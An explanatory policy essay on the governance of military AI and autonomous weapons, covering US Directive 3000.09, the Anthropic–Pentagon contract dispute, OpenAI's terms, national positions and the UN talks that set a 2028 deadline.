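The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It sets out how the armed forces must design, test and approve autonomous weapons. It does not ban them or require a person to approve every shot, though people often believe it does one or the other. Other rules cover most decision-support software.

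### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the American government explained that no single level suits every weapon and situation. An officer who lets a ship's gun fire at incoming missiles for the next hour may have exercised enough judgment, because he or she knows roughly what the gun can hit. Giving a drone over a town the same permission might not involve enough judgment. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* notes that commanders and operators must also comply with the law of war and applicable treaties.

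Some of the directive's engineering rules are more specific. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. A drone with permission to search one valley for 20 minutes therefore can't carry on into the next valley on its own. This rule is the closest the directive comes to requiring a pause, and it applies when the machine has left the conditions its commander planned for.

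The Pentagon normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. Its policy chief and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. The table applies these rules to some examples.

| Weapon | Does it need senior review? |
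|---|---|
| A drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks those it finds | Yes |
| A gun that chooses people and fires at them by itself | Yes, even if an operator can stop it |
| A drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has picked | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| A supervised gun that protects a crewed ship or base from a sudden missile attack | No |
| A supervised weapon that shoots down objects attacking a deployed drone or uncrewed boat | No |
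| A jammer that picks enemy radars by itself and disables them without lethal force | No |

The exemptions mostly cover weapons that target objects in self-defence. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

Maven applies no force, so it isn't a weapon under the directive. The law of war and the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI still apply to it, but no equivalent panel of three has to approve a new ranking program before staff use it. The directive requires two senior reviews for a drone that chooses among forty lorries and attacks one, but neither review for a program that ranks the same lorries for an officer, even if the officer approves the first one after four seconds.

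The directive may soon change. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, and the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, summarising a Washington Post investigation. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. Because the directive is policy, not law, a defence secretary can rewrite the standard of human judgment without a vote in Congress.

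### An "AI-first" force

In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and told officials to remove obstacles to adopting the technology, including slow testing and approval. He argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk than using AI that is imperfectly aligned with its users' intentions. One of the memo's leading projects would use AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

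That ordering of risks is defensible for some software, such as a program that schedules lorry repairs, because mechanics will notice its mistakes and those mistakes need not kill anyone. It is much harder to defend for a program that ranks targets, because staff may discover an error only after the strike, as they did at Minab.

In March, within weeks of that strike, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. This status gives a project a lasting place in the budget, so it no longer depends on officials renewing their support. The change should make it easier to pay for testing and training over many years, but it also makes Maven harder to abandon if the tests go badly.

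In his memo, Hegseth also told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. A supplier who signs such a contract can't forbid a use the law permits. No American law bans fully autonomous weapons, so the clause would leave limits on them to the Pentagon's own policy. Anthropic had already signed a contract with narrower terms.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude went into use on classified networks. The company's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both exclusions. The dispute became public after reports in early 2026 that American forces had used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then the leader of Venezuela.

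Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's case in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that proper oversight for such weapons didn't yet exist. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI can assemble scattered records, many of them legal to buy, into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not yet adapted to this.

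Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how commanders made operational decisions.

If Parnell was right about the Pentagon's intentions, Anthropic's exceptions would have restricted the Pentagon little at the time. But those intentions could change during the contract, and the Pentagon had a reasonable worry about who would interpret the terms. Suppose a hundred drones attack a base and the only workable defence uses Claude to assign targets to guns. A commander can't wait for lawyers to decide whether the defence is "fully autonomous". Voters can also remove a president who sets bad military policy, but they have no such power over Anthropic.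 The company could answer that it was declining to sell its product for a use it thought the product unfit for, as an engine maker might refuse to certify an engine for aircraft. That answer is strong for weapons, where Anthropic knows the model's faults better than the Pentagon does, but weaker for surveillance, where its objection was mainly about the law.

Neither side gave way. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. The United States had used that kind of label mainly against firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Claude was still part of Maven when the war with Iran began the next day.

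Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the label and Trump's order. She found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism, which would violate the constitutional right to free speech. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from another supplier. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel label based on a different law, so Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts while that case continued. Both decisions were provisional and concerned how the government had treated the company. Neither settled whether a supplier may restrict what an army does with its software.

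The Pentagon ended the contract and had other suppliers. GenAI.mil, its general platform for staff, offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order. It also claimed to rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and making high-stakes automated decisions about people. But its published wording on weapons is narrower, and bars the Pentagon from using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

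That clause depends on what the policy requires. Under the 2023 directive, three officials can approve a weapon that attacks without further human input, so the clause would not clearly forbid OpenAI's model from directing one, whereas Anthropic's exception would have. OpenAI replied to such criticism that the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed, so a looser directive would not loosen the contract. The company also keeps the model on cloud servers, which makes it hard to use in a drone that has lost its radio link, and involves its own security-cleared engineers. After further criticism, it added stronger wording on the surveillance of Americans.

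Restricting a model to data centres may be a more effective limit than requiring "human control" in writing. Such a model can't steer a drone once jamming cuts the connection between them, whereas outsiders have no way to tell whether a particular use meets the "human control" standard.

None of these terms would have prevented the use that most worries critics of decision support. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude could help rank targets in Maven as long as a person approved each strike.

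### Britain, China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine

The five countries all say that people should keep some control over force, but they disagree about what this rules out. Several set out their views at a preparatory meeting in Geneva in September 2026, recorded in the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Britain's 2022 policy opposes weapons that operate without human involvement suited to the context, but the government has resisted specifying what that involvement must be. At the September meeting, the British delegate praised the expert group's work and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support", but didn't call for a binding treaty. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, connects Britain's plans in this area with worries about human control and with the defence ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Without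 such records, Britain would struggle to show that its software made strikes safer.

China nominally supports a ban on autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover almost none, and an army could escape it by adding a switch to end the attack. In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted China among the countries seeking new law, but noted that it wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, which would leave countries free to develop and build them. In September 2026 the Chinese delegate asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", which commits China to very little.

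Russia's delegate was more direct, saying there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does to people the law protects. Arkin argues something similar, but on the condition that the machines can first tell fighters from civilians. The delegate called human control important but said each state should decide what form it takes. Russia also wants all discussion to stay in the one forum where it has a veto.

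In the dispute over Lavender, Israel's military said that its analysts must examine each target independently, which is a rule about decision support. Israel abstained on the first UN resolution about autonomous weapons in 2023, and in December 2025 it was one of five countries to vote against a resolution on military AI in general.

Ukraine's officials tend to explain what particular weapons do. The defence ministry's description of its interceptor drones amounts to a rule that a human must approve their use, but the tests in Crimea that Fedorov described show that this rule does not apply to all weapons. Ukraine is under daily attack and has obvious reasons to keep the option of using weapons without human approval, which Russia is already testing.

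### Promises about military AI in general

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the main international text that covers decision support. It explicitly counts decision-support systems as military AI. The United States launched the Declaration in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, including Britain, Israel and Ukraine, but China and Russia have not.

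Governments that endorse the Declaration promise to give senior officials oversight of the most consequential uses, to test systems for well-defined purposes, and to make sure they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also promise to train users to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. These promises are sensible, and several would have helped at Minab. But the Declaration isn't binding and created no inspectors, so a country can endorse it, give its officers a one-hour course and claim to have complied.

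Support for even this kind of promise has weakened among the largest powers. Since 2023, countries have met at summits on responsible military AI in The Hague, Seoul and, in February 2026, A Coruña in Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the joint text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

The UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 in December 2025 for a resolution on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. The resolution only arranged informal discussions in Geneva. Those discussions could not have constrained the United States, so its opposition is some evidence of how little it wanted from the UN on this subject by then.

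But votes against a text can be hard to interpret, because a government may accept the principle and dislike the wording, the forum or the precedent. On the same day, Britain, France and the United States voted against a demand for human control over nuclear command systems, although Britain and the United States had already promised to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### What the expert group agreed

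Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At a review conference in 2021, they failed to agree to open negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch blamed mainly India, Israel, Russia and the United States, and noted that an American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct had won little support.

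In 2023, members gave a group of government experts a limited task. Under the United Nations text, the group had to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" can be a treaty or a voluntary code, so both sides could take part. The experts had 30 days of formal meetings over three years and adopted their report at the end of the last meeting, in early September 2026.

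Apart from its description of lethal autonomous weapons, the most important part of the report is the requirement for control and human judgment to use them lawfully. The Italian delegate noted that people may exercise these "directly or indirectly". "Indirectly" could cover an officer who limits a drone to an empty stretch of sea and then loses contact with it, but also one who only chose its type of target that morning. The report also includes prohibitions, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility.

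The text had been stronger. In August, ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the draft for capturing much of the discussion. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what then disappeared:

- mentions of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- mentions of the design and development of weapons
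- the mention of ethical considerations
- all international law apart from the law of war

Dropping the other branches of law matters most outside the battlefield. Human rights law governs how a government treats protesters, for example, and the law of war doesn't apply to a riot.

The draft had also contained a rule on targets proposed by AI. According to IANS, it would have required people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack, and American and Russian diplomats had it removed. Fakti, relaying the same investigation, says the rule covered only "certain" targets. Neither quotes the clause, so it is unclear whether it applied to a list that software gives a planner the day before an attack, or only to targets that a weapon finds for itself. If it covered the planner's list, it was the only provision in the talks that would have applied to the main way armies use AI now.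 Even then, a twenty-second glance would have counted as "review" unless the rule also required time and evidence.

There is fairly good evidence that Russia and the United States weakened the text. The Washington Post, drawing on documents and three people who knew what happened in the closed sessions, reported that the two delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day. Each brought about ten legal experts, nearly double the number from many other countries. One source called the process "death by a thousand small cuts". Human Rights Watch also names Russia and the United States, but its wording, "certain states, including", leaves room for others. The State Department and the Russian foreign ministry didn't respond to the newspaper. At the September meeting, Austria complained on the record that important paragraphs had been deleted and that "a few delegations", which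 it didn't name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

The American delegate, by contrast, called the outcome a collective success that explained why obeying the law requires control and human judgment. The United States wanted more time for the missing subjects, including when armies should review a weapon again after modifying it.

Some of what was cut from the draft may remain in a weaker form. The group's chair told the September meeting that the measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. Nobody can understand the effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably, so a government could argue that the report still excludes such weapons. Another government could disagree because the experts deliberately removed the word "predictable".

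Just before the group adopted the report, Türkiye's delegate said that the passages on control and human judgment set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon, according to a United Nations transcript of the session. She added that "must" in the text refers only to duties a country already has, and that Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I. On that reading, the report would not oblige Türkiye to change anything, so two countries can accept the same paragraph and disagree about whether it requires anything.

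### The vote in New York

The Geneva talks work by consensus, but the General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons aren't binding, but the votes show how many states support them. In 2023 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a first text by 164 votes to 5, with China and Israel among eight abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia and India voted against. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) gives the vote on a second resolution, in December 2024, as 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. A 2025 General Assembly resolution asked the Geneva experts to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations".

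The committee voted again in October 2026. According to A News, the Red Cross counts 163 states in favour of the resolution and describes it as a call to negotiate an instrument.

Other counts of support are much lower because they measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch found that 76 states backed moving to negotiations in Geneva, including 70 of the convention's 128 members, or about 55 per cent. In 2025 it counted more than 120 countries that supported negotiating a treaty in some forum. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 pushed for binding rules around the time of the November conference. A government can vote for "an instrument" in New York and still prefer a voluntary one, so the figure of 163 shows wide support for negotiating but not for any particular rule.

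### The conference that chose 2028

Guterres wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. In August, he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) renewed their appeal, saying that "the risks have intensified" (ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). The ICRC asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. At the convention's review conference in November, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations, but their proposal failed, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

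The main dispute was over the word "negotiate". The conference's president told reporters that some delegations refused to accept it. Early on 21 November members settled on a weaker word. English-language reports give it as "elaborate", while Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing a French-speaking Swiss broadcaster, gives it as "develop". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described the result as "a mandate for high contracting parties to elaborate within two years". The experts will work on an instrument until 2028 and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol to the convention.

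The failed conference of 2021 also told experts to "elaborate", but only "possible measures", and they had ten days of meetings. The new mandate is for an instrument, and it follows a report that already contains many of the parts. That is progress, though not much for five years. A country that opposes binding rules can help write the text until 2028 and then block any move to make it binding, because decisions require consensus.

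Nakamitsu called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down", and its director argued that delay endangers civilians because armies already have the technology on battlefields. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, complained that states had decided it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

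The campaigners have a good case on timing. Two years is a long time for this technology, and Anna Hehir, also of the Future of Life Institute, expects the weapons to spread to criminals and armed groups because they are easy to buy or build. A treaty between governments would not stop someone who builds a drone in a garage, but it could reduce how many such weapons governments make, sell and lose. Some of the figures writers cite are weaker evidence of urgency. Mother Jones cites a UN finding that drones caused more than 80 per cent of 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, but the figure includes drones under full human control. Activists themselves told reporters that weapons that strike independently have appeared only in select cases so far.

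Supporters of a treaty also want legal clarity. In September, Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" and argued that another round of discussion would not settle what three years of talks had left open. Switzerland would accept a mixture of binding rules and political promises. That might be the most likely compromise, with a short list of bans in the binding part and advice on testing and training in the political part.

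Opponents give different reasons. Russia sees no need for new law. India told the September meeting that countries face different security conditions, and it didn't want rules to stigmatise new technology or hold back research. The American delegate asked for more sessions, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how each country applies existing law. If the United States used such an exchange to describe how it tests its drones, other countries could copy the method or find its faults. But a voluntary exchange gives countries no reason to reveal their failures, from which others would learn the most.

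### Going around the veto

Campaigners have argued since at least 2021 that willing countries should write a treaty outside the convention, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states to look for a procedural way forward if consensus failed. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of members can call a conference on a new protocol. This would stop a country from vetoing the talks, though it might still be able to veto their result.

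South Africa wants a clear mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the talks outside the convention, because separate forums could deepen the divisions. South Korea and Japan stressed the need to keep the major military powers involved. A treaty would not bind Russia or the United States if they stayed out, and those two countries reportedly removed the human review of AI targets from the September report.

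But getting those countries to agree also means accepting a weaker text, and the September text gives some idea of how weak. A treaty made outside the convention could explicitly require human review and bind perhaps a hundred countries from the start. Some of them buy weapons from the powers that would stay out, and a manufacturer may prefer to build one version that all its customers can legally use. The treaty could also put pressure on armies that fight alongside its members. Whether it would protect more people than a weaker text that includes Russia and the United States depends on how much each would change what armies do. The convention's members have until 2028 to show that their text would make a difference.
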